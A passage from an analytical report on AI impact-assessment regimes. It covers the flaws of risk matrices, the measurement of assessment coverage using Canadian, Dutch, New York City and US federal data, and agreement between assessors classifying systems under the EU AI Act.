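| Probability | Severity | Risk | Tier |
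|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every risk rated medium is now smaller than every risk rated low. Cox calls this "worse than useless" because the grid orders every such pair wrongly, while a coin toss would order half of them correctly.

Adding cells reduces the errors but can't remove them. On a graph, risks of equal size lie along a downward curve, while the edges of cells are horizontal and vertical, so some cells must contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Cox asked which requirements a grid could still meet, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the answer step by step. Every risk in the top category should exceed every risk in the bottom one. As probability and severity both rise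 steadily, the rating shouldn't go from bottom to top without passing through the middle. Risks of equal size should also get the same rating, as far as possible, in the top and bottom categories.

Only one three-by-three grid with three colours meets these conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three are yellow. Even then, the colours reliably rank only red above green. If each axis is divided into equal thirds, a 33% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, with a risk of 0.33, while a 34% chance of an outcome about a third as bad is yellow, though its risk is only 0.12. Most of the petroleum engineering papers in a review described by JPT, an oil industry magazine, used inconsistently coloured grids, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

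Grids also lose much information. Cox calculated that a typical matrix may compare fewer than 10% of random pairs of hazards both correctly and unambiguously. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which a US military standard would rate a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour as medium and a leak of ten pounds once a week as high, even though the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

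### Grids in use

Cox's worst case requires severe harms to be rarer than mild ones. That pattern is probably common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether a risk matrix misranked 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, which is very unfavourable to the matrix, yet it put no infection in the wrong order. The researchers found reversals only after they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones.

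This offers users of matrices only limited reassurance. Only two of the infections rated above the lowest tier, so there were few chances for an error to appear, and the researchers had assigned the severity values by judgement. The lowest tier also covered a thousandfold range of risk. It grouped HIV, which was extremely rare in donated blood, with mild and common viruses.

Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using risk matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, also defends matrices because they give quick results in a workshop and help present data, but he concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a later article with the same title as Cox's, Talbot (2023) argues that many critics blame the tool for flaws in the method of using it. In *The risk matrix approach*,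 Lemmens, Lopes van Balen and colleagues (2022) report that a matrix helped them weigh probability against impact when they wrote clinical guidelines.

These defences are reasonable when a matrix is used as an aid to discussion. They don't apply well to impact tiers, because the tier determines which safeguards the law requires, and the people in the workshop can't overrule a silly result unless the scheme lets them.

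Few experiments have tested whether people understand risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 people in the UK answered questions about invented flood risks. In the first, people with a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions right, and people with a short paragraph of text got 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, each step on the scales stood for a fivefold increase. People who saw the steps labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4 correct answers, against 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. Changing the labels takes almost no effort, though officials who regularly fill in matrices may do better than these participants, who were members of the public reading finished ones.

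Colours can mislead as well. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre found that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. Tiers could similarly lead a team to spend its safety budget on moving a system just under a cut-off, when a larger risk reduction elsewhere would leave the tier unchanged.

### What the repairs cost

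One fix is to let any very grave answer set a minimum tier, whatever the other answers add up to. This stops trivial answers from offsetting one that indicates a possible death, and nobody has to estimate a probability. But it can raise almost every system to that tier, since nearly any system could conceivably contribute to a death. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) found the same flaw in the UK Met Office's matrix as written, which gives a yellow warning to some hazards in the lowest row of likelihood. That row includes likelihoods arbitrarily close to zero, so applying the matrix literally would keep the country under a permanent warning. In practice, the Met Office requires some small likelihood before it issues one.

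Minimum-tier rules are also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose any of 20 questions can trigger the top tier, and a team has a 2% chance of wrongly giving the triggering answer to each one. If the mistakes are independent, about a third of the systems that belong in a lower tier will end up in the top tier. A designer should therefore reserve the rule for a few questions with clear factual answers.

Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, propose a version that takes probability into account. For heavy rain, a forecaster estimates the chance of more than 100 mm, more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm, finds the cell in the grid that matches each estimate, and issues the warning for the highest cell. The categories overlap on purpose. Suppose the forecaster instead rated moderate, severe and extreme rain separately, with a 10% threshold for each. A 9% chance of each would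 bring no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate rain would be 27%. An 11% chance of moderate rain alone would bring a yellow warning.

An AI team could likewise estimate the chance that its system causes someone to lose more than $1,000, lose more than $10,000, or die. Real probabilities are hard to produce for a new system, but an evaluator could check them later. Taggart and Wilke provide scoring rules that give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

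Multiplication is the correct rule for a single harm, but only with real quantities. Many schemes multiply ranks instead. For example, engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis rate severity from 1 to 10 and multiply it by other ratings, although Krisper points out that multiplication has no defined meaning for ranks. Suppose each rank on a scale of 1 to 5 stands for five times the one below it, as in the flood experiment. Two middle ranks give 3 × 3 = 9, and the lowest and highest give 1 × 5 = 5, but the underlying risks are equal, since 25 × 25 and 1 × 625 are both 625. Adding the ranks correctly gives both risks the same score, 6.

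Multiplying estimates also magnifies their uncertainty. If a team's estimates of probability, severity and people exposed could each be too low by a factor of three, the result could be too low by a factor of 27. One careless answer close to zero can make a grave risk look negligible. Multiplying also gives little weight to a severe harm that affects few people, and a government may reject that weighting on grounds of rights.

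Fitting the weights to outcomes would show which questions predict harm, but it requires trustworthy records as well as many cases. Fitted weights reproduce the patterns in past data. Krisper cites the scoring scheme that Austria's employment service introduced in 2018, which used historical data to predict people's chances of finding work and gave women lower chances than men. In a questionnaire for AI systems, unreported harms would lower the weights of the questions that should have predicted them.

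Successful safeguards would distort the weights in the same direction. If they evened out the harm rates above and below the cut-off, as in the invented example of 1,000 systems, the answers that put systems in the top tier would not predict harm in a regression. A government that lowered the weights of those answers would remove the safeguards that were working. To avoid this, it would need to record which safeguards each system had and when they took effect, and compare systems with similar answers but different safeguards.

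## Which systems are never assessed or reported

A questionnaire can't sort a system that nobody puts through it, even if its scoring is sound. Coverage, the share of in-scope systems with an assessment, is hard to measure because a list of completed assessments omits the systems that were never assessed. An evaluator has to get a list of in-scope systems from another source.

### How to count coverage

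To measure coverage, the evaluator starts with a list of AI systems compiled separately from the assessments, removes those the rules don't apply to, and calculates what share of the rest have an assessment. If a government lists 300 systems, the rules apply to 100, and 40 of those have an assessment, coverage is 40%. Dividing by all 300 would give 13%, but that would count 200 systems that never needed an assessment as missing one.

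Often nobody can tell whether the rules cover a system, so coverage is best reported as a range. If another 50 systems might be in scope and none of them has an assessment, coverage is between 27% and 40%.

The official list will also miss some systems, and a second list can help estimate how many. Ecologists use this method to count animals. Suppose the official list has 200 systems in scope, and journalists working separately find 90, of which 60 are also on the official list. If the official list includes the same two-thirds share of all systems, the true total is about 300. This estimate is probably too low, because well-known systems are likely to appear on both lists.

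A plain count of systems also gives each one the same weight. A department could assess 40 minor tools, skip the one that handles a million claims, and report coverage of 98%. Counting the people affected as well as the systems would help.

### Canada's register of 409 systems

In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first federal AI register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Departments must publish the results of their impact assessments, but dividing the number of published results by 409 may give a misleading estimate of the share of systems assessed.

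Canada's directive requires an assessment only for systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, such as whether someone gets a benefit or a permit. A tool that helps staff search their own documents doesn't need one, so the share of systems assessed shouldn't be calculated out of all registered systems. Das and colleagues found that departments use 86% of the registered systems internally, for efficiency, which leaves about 57 others.

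But 57 is probably the wrong denominator too, because a tool that only officials use can still shape decisions about the public. Claimants never see the employment insurance model described earlier, for example, but it needed an assessment because it affects their benefits.

Assessment coverage can look very low or fairly high depending on which systems are counted as needing an assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that departments had published 40 assessments, all for registered systems within the directive's scope. Coverage would be 10% if every system in the register needed an assessment, but 70% if only the 57 non-internal systems did. If half of the internal systems also supported decisions about clients, about 233 systems would need one, and coverage would be 17%.

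A system's stage and age can also explain why it has no published assessment. The register includes both early initiatives and fully operational tools, but departments publish their results shortly before a system goes into use. The directive applied to new systems from April 2020, so a department may have no assessment for an older system without breaking any rule.

An evaluator would struggle to apply these filters from the register alone. Das and colleagues report that entries include a system's description, main users, status, developer, data sources and use of personal information. Their main complaint is that the register describes the technology but leaves out how much discretion staff keep when they use it. Whether a system supports a decision about a client depends on that discretion. Two more fields would solve most of the problem, one stating whether the system makes or supports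 such a decision and one linking to its assessment or to the reason it has none.

The register can also omit systems. A department might not think of a program that refuses applications by following fixed rules as AI, even though it makes automated decisions. An evaluator can therefore also check whether the system in each published assessment appears in the register. The World Privacy Forum lists the federal police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans among the bodies that have assessed systems, so their assessments are a place to start. Independent researchers can identify more systems. Das and colleagues cite Redden, who used freedom-of-information requests to trace how Canadian governments use big data. They report that such studies have found fragmented records and little voluntary disclosure.

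### What 70 Dutch organisations knew about their systems

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit, asked 70 government organisations to list every AI system they were using or testing, or had tested in the previous five years. All of them replied, naming 433 systems in total. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended, and the status of five was unknown.

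Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the government's public algorithm register, so an outsider could have learned little from it. This doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, because many of the systems were experiments or had ended, and government policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to publish those with a large impact. Still, progress seems to have been slow. In August 2025, four months before the deadline, the Dutch cabinet conceded that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

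The auditors also asked whether anyone had weighed each system's risks and documented doing so. The table covers the 287 systems in use or on trial.

| Documented risk assessment? | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Organisation didn't know | 74 | 26% |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), reports that organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems. That figure counts every "didn't know" answer as a "no". Coverage could have been as high as 72%, depending on how many of the 74 "didn't know" systems had been assessed. But an organisation that can't say whether it has assessed a system is unlikely to be acting on the assessment.

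Even a firm "no" is weak evidence of non-compliance. The Dutch government had no single AI risk assessment that every organisation had to use. Most of the reported assessments were privacy assessments, and some were quick scans. Several organisations planned to do an assessment only when a trial became a working system, and others thought they didn't need one because a system used public information or no personal data. These explanations are reasonable for a prototype that drafts summaries, but less reassuring for the 30 systems that organisations themselves rated high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a third of which had no risk assessment.

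The audit left out military and national security systems, simple rule-based programs, and staff members' own use of tools such as ChatGPT. The auditors did not check whether the organisations' lists were complete. One organisation said that IT systems increasingly contain AI, so there was a real chance of acquiring AI, and its risks, from a supplier without knowing it. Organisations had bought 29% of the systems in use or on trial from outside, not counting any they had failed to notice.

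### New York employers who decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on the same kind of self-assessment, although it has no tiers. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. The employer decides whether the law covers its tool.

The city's rules give employers a lot of discretion in that decision. They cover a tool if the employer relies only on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions people have reached. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

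*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured whether a job seeker could find employers' bias audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes per employer, and the researchers then checked the students' findings. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

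The students found no posted audit for 95% of employers, but this doesn't show that all of those employers were ignoring the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool falls outside it. It might also still be looking for an auditor, be keeping its audit private, have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or have informed applicants by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which an outsider can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that has no duty under it, "null compliance".

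The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, which is unknown. If, hypothetically, a fifth did, 14 audits would mean that about 26% of those employers had complied. If four-fifths did, the rate would be about 7%. Some of the 14 may also have had no duty to post an audit, since one employer in the study posted one with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't apply to its tool.

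The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. They may have been right, and firms that reply to such an email may differ from the rest. Still, the answers suggest that many audits are missing because employers decided that the law didn't cover them. One company had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York, which removes them from the count but might be a result the law's supporters welcome.

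The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University students, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. A longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching for audits. By November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits, and had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry estimate that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the audit requirement doesn't cover software that only stores applications.

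The difficulty arose partly because the city had no central collection of audits. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues could verify it. Evaluators may therefore be unable to reconstruct later the coverage they could have measured in 2023. A government can prevent this at little expense by requiring organisations to file each report with the regulator, which would keep the old versions.

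A regulator could settle what outsiders can't, but New York City's did little to try. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the city's enforcement agency checked 32 posted bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

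These 17 cases are better evidence of non-compliance than hundreds of missing audits, because someone checked documents against the law's requirements. But they concern the quality of posted audits, and DLA Piper describes them as potential violations. They don't show how many employers failed to post a required audit.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system on which enforcement depends. When they called the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the enforcement agency. An evaluator can therefore infer almost nothing about compliance from a low number of complaints in New York. The agency has since agreed to fix how it routes complaints and to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations could show how much weight a hiring manager gives to a score, which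 investigators cannot learn by searching a website.

### How US agencies decide that a use is "high-impact"

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, more than double the 1,757 reported for 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The think tank Brookings puts the increase at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. GovExec also reports that 56 agencies took part, while Brookings counts 41.

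A longer list can mean more AI use or better reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which is more than a quarter of the whole increase if 2,100 is the right starting point. A spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that NASA's actual use had not changed much, and that its list now included research projects it used to leave out. The same caution applies to New York City, whose spokesperson answered a critical state audit by pointing to the record number of tools on the city's latest list. The city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

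An AI use listed on the federal inventory triggers safeguards only if the agency labels it "high-impact", so this is a two-tier scheme in which agencies classify their own uses. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo by the head of the government's personnel office, explains how an agency makes that decision. The memo covers hiring, but the underlying rules apply to other uses too.

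A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health, job or access to services. Some kinds of use, including screening job applicants, are presumed to be high-impact. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't fit the definition. If the use is still classed as high-impact, the agency must follow minimum risk practices or ask the chief AI officer to waive some of them.

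A use of AI can be high-impact even when a person signs the decision, if the software's output is "a principal basis" for it. In Kupor's view, software that screens résumés usually isn't a principal basis if it finds and summarises the relevant facts and an official then reads the whole application and justifies the decision from it. If officials in practice just approve the software's output, the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure. The memo applies the same test to software that recommends which applicants to reject as unqualified.

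There is a good argument for this test, because it looks at what happens rather than at who signs, and a summary that someone really checks is less dangerous than a score that nobody questions. But it makes the tier depend on how carefully busy officials read, which can change within a month of launch even if the software doesn't. An inventory doesn't show outsiders how carefully officials read. An agency could measure this by planting errors in a sample of AI summaries and counting how many the officials catch.

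Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision. Friedler thought it much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would cover many more uses, including some harmless ones, but officials would probably agree on the answer more often.

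The older rule was closer to Friedler's question. In 2024 agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. After the definition changed, the number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). NASA's research projects would have lowered that share even without the new definition, so following individual uses from one year to the next is more useful.

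Brookings could match just over 1,000 of the AI uses from 2024 to 2025 by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Eight others gained it. The 32 include software that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

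Agencies also listed 110 uses that they first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, about one for every four that they labelled high-impact. FedScoop reports that some agencies removed the label around April 2026, when they had to bring high-impact uses into line with the minimum practices or stop using them. They may have removed it to avoid those requirements, or the deadline may have made them check their labels properly for the first time. The narrower definition also excludes some uses that the old one covered. To find out whether any agency misapplied the rules, someone would have to compare the 110 written explanations with how staff work.

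Agencies were clearly required to report on the uses they labeled high-impact, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about testing, impact assessment, monitoring or appeals. This doesn't establish that agencies skipped the safeguards, since an agency may have tested a system and left the field blank. Some agencies added detail around the April deadline, so part of the gap was due to late reporting.

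### Telling ignorance and delay from avoidance

The right remedy for a missing assessment depends on why it is missing. Training won't get an agency to report a system it is hiding, and a stricter penalty won't help if the agency doesn't know it has the system.

| Cause | What would point to it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal scope | The rules plainly exclude the system | Wider rules |
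| Discretion | Organisations with similar tools reach different conclusions | A published reason for every exclusion |
| Ignorance | Staff can't list their own systems | Searches of purchasing records, questions to suppliers |
| Late publication | The assessment exists, or appears after the deadline | Published due dates and filing dates |
| Avoidance | The organisation knew of a duty or a bad result and withheld it | Inspections, access to internal records |

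Legal exclusions can keep many AI systems out of public view even when agencies follow the rules. The federal inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The US tax agency had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research efforts, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. That left at most 61 for the public to see. GAO also found that the agency's internal list didn't include all the ways it was using AI.

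Where organizations have discretion to exclude systems, the most practical remedy is to require a record of every exclusion. US agencies must already write one when they exclude a use that is presumed to be high-impact, and the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies to register systems that they had exempted from its high-risk rules. An employer that decides New York's law doesn't apply leaves no record of that decision. Such records give auditors a list of decisions to sample from, though they don't make the decisions right.

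The clearest case of non-compliance is a small one involving the US Small Business Administration (SBA). MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024. Its first appeared in March 2026, after the government's extended deadline of 28 January. Unlike New York's count, the absence of an inventory proves a breach, because every agency of this kind had to publish one and anyone could see that the SBA hadn't.

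The SBA's failure to publish its AI inventories seems to have been mostly due to ignorance and poor records. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* reports that from 2021 to 2023, officials believed the agency had no uses to report. They told GAO they couldn't determine why nobody had published the inventories, because documents were missing and the responsible staff had left. The public may not have lost much, since the inventory the agency eventually published listed seven uses, all in early development. If the agency had been required to publish even an empty list, someone would at least have had to check for uses each year.

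Avoidance is the hardest cause to prove, because proving it requires evidence of what the organisation knew. Self-classification gives organisations a reason to rate their systems low, as Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, pointed out about the Dutch government. But this incentive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, and the Dutch auditors didn't test whether the ratings were too low.

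The best evidence of deliberate withholding comes from New York. Wright and colleagues describe a companion study in which several audit firms said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by Local Law 144 and then declined to post the audits. The clients may have wanted to avoid lawsuits. A bias audit reports how often a tool selects each group compared with the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help someone sue the employer under other laws. The fines for not posting are at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

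The posted audits are consistent with employers publishing good results and keeping bad ones private. Only nine of the 386 ratios in them were below 0.8, while auditors told the interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. If employers are withholding bad results, the missing audits are not a random sample, and an evaluator who relied on the public ones would think hiring tools are fairer than they are.

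## Whether different assessors give the same system the same tier

The tier a system receives may depend on who fills in the form. To test this, researchers give several assessors the same description of a system, have them choose a tier without conferring, and count how often they agree. The raw count can overstate how reliable a scheme is, because assessors who put most systems in the same tier will often agree by chance.

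### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two officials each sort the same 100 systems into a high tier and a low tier.

| | Second official: high | Second official: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official: high | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First official: low | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two officials agree on 84 of the 100 systems. If each had picked 20 systems for the high tier at random, they would agree on 68 on average (4 high and 64 low). Cohen's kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each official had instead put half the systems in the high tier and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50 and kappa would be 0.68.

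Kappa is lower in the first case because the officials agree mostly on the systems that are easy to rate, which are the majority. Of the 20 systems that the first official rated high, the second rated only 12 high.

With more than two tiers, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement more when the ratings are further apart. The choice of weights can greatly affect the result. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven methods of governing AI on a four-point scale. They gave the same score to five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights and 0.74 with weights chosen in advance. One more match would have raised the weighted figure to 0.87.

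Weighted agreement scores, which penalize small differences less than large ones, suit impact tiers less well than most scales because a difference of one tier can be serious. In Canada, a human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. Reporting how often assessors fall on the same side of each cut-off would be more useful. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), a test of a compliance tool, uses a measure of this kind for its five experts' ratings.

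For larger groups, or when some assessors skip systems, researchers can use Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. By Krippendorff's standard, an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions.

### What makes a system high-risk in the EU

Most studies of whether people classify AI systems consistently are based on the EU's AI Act. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires some others to disclose their use of AI, and places few requirements on the rest. Under Article 6, a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

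The first route is Annex I, a list of EU laws covering products such as machinery, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or marking exams. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) counted 20 laws in Annex I, and 8 areas with 24 sub-areas in Annex III.

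Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
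- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it had to document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and give regulators the documents on request. A regulator that doubts the provider's decision can evaluate the system and overrule the provider. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty and keeping the documentation duty in the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of Articles 6(4) and 49(2), where readers can check which duties remain.

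The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It also clarified the Act's scope in places, so the 2024 text is no longer reliable on every detail. Because the high-risk rules don't apply yet, regulators have not been able to enforce the classification, and researchers can test only how people read the rules.

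Official guidance has been slow too. The Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft explains terms such as "intended purpose", gives examples, and covers human involvement, AI agents and the Article 6(3) exemption. The guidelines won't be binding, but regulators will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

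### Systems that experts could not place

Several German studies have classified whole lists of systems. They show how often the rules leave experts unsure, but they don't measure agreement, because no two assessors independently classified the same list.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) covers 106 AI systems from a public library of examples, in ten business functions such as marketing and purchasing. appliedAI, an initiative that promotes AI in European industry, worked out a method with partner companies and applied it to the drafts of the law that existed at the time.

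| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

Between 18% and 58% of the systems would be high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases turned out. The uncertainty varied widely by business function. In human resources, 9 of the 10 systems were high-risk, and in marketing and sales, 13 of the 14 were low-risk, but in accounting and finance, 7 of the 10 were unclear.

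Much of the doubt was about what the law meant. For example, the drafts covered AI used in law enforcement "on behalf of" a public authority, but it was unclear whether this included a bank that must look for money laundering. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class, while the European institutions it spoke to suggested that most unclear cases could fall into the lower one. Both views may have been self-interested, since industry groups had a reason to show that the draft was burdensome and its drafters had the opposite incentive.

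In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) worked with experts in computer science and law to classify German AI products and projects from another public list. They found that the Act's 2021 draft would regulate about 30% of them and that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. They warned that the list was not representative.

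### Why 25% of startups is not 25% of applications

The largest study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), classified 628 German AI startups under the final Act. Software collected 2,451 uses of AI from public sources such as the startups' websites. Five language models voted on the class of each use, and two human reviewers checked the results. The institute gave each startup the class of its riskiest use.

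Of the 628 startups, 69 could not be classified. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties, and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 23% if none of the 69 were high-risk and 34% if all of them were.

In 2021 the Commission forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute concludes that the forecast doesn't hold for German AI startups, but its figures don't establish this. The Commission's forecast was about applications, while the institute counted companies, which averaged about four uses each. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, such as medical software makers, so the share of applications that are high-risk could well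 be above 7%. But if each of the 142 startups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, which is near the bottom of the Commission's range.

The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption because the Commission hadn't yet explained how it worked. Ignoring it can only have raised the high-risk count. The sample matters too, since startups that sell AI may differ from the many organisations that use it for routine office work. The institute classified each use separately, so it could remove the biggest obstacle to a comparison by publishing the share of uses that were high-risk.

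The study also reports that the language models' class matched the final one for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.84. This high agreement may be inflated, because the reviewers were deciding whether to accept the models' answer and may have let some doubtful ones stand. They moved 55 startups out of the high-risk class and none into it. The models may have been overcautious, or the reviewers may have looked harder at answers that would burden a company. The study doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed before they discussed a case, which would have been a better test of reliability.

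### A decision tree and sixteen assessors

Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) tested agreement most directly in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. They asked 16 people who work in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, to sort eight AI systems into the four risk classes of the Act's 2021 draft. Participants had the relevant parts of the law and a one-sentence description of each system. Four systems were obvious cases taken from the draft, such as a spam filter, and four were hard cases from the literature.

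Each participant classified four systems from the legal text alone and the other four with a decision tree of 20 questions. The researchers rotated the systems, so eight people classified each one without the tree and eight with it.

| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Alpha, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Alpha, hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

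All of these alphas are far below 0.67, the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Without the tree, people with a legal background agreed with each other more than the others did, but their alpha was only 0.51 on the obvious cases and 0.20 on the hard ones.

The tree raised accuracy on obvious cases slightly, from 65.6% to 71.9%, or from 21 to 23 correct answers out of 32. On hard cases, agreement fell almost to the level expected by chance. With only eight answers per system, this drop could be random, but there is no sign that the tree helped with these cases.

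The tree's first question may explain part of the problem. Assessors have to decide whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values, which is the judgement people find difficult. One participant asked, "When does it become significant harm?" People using the same tree can therefore take different branches at the first step.

The low scores may exaggerate how much people would disagree in practice. Participants spent about a minute and a half on each system, and some complained that they had to guess what it did. Someone who knows a system well and has a week to classify it should do better. The test also made people choose one class, although a system can be both high-risk and subject to transparency duties. The researchers listed two possible classes for two of the hard cases, so people could have given different answers that were both defensible.

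### Practitioners who classify their own systems

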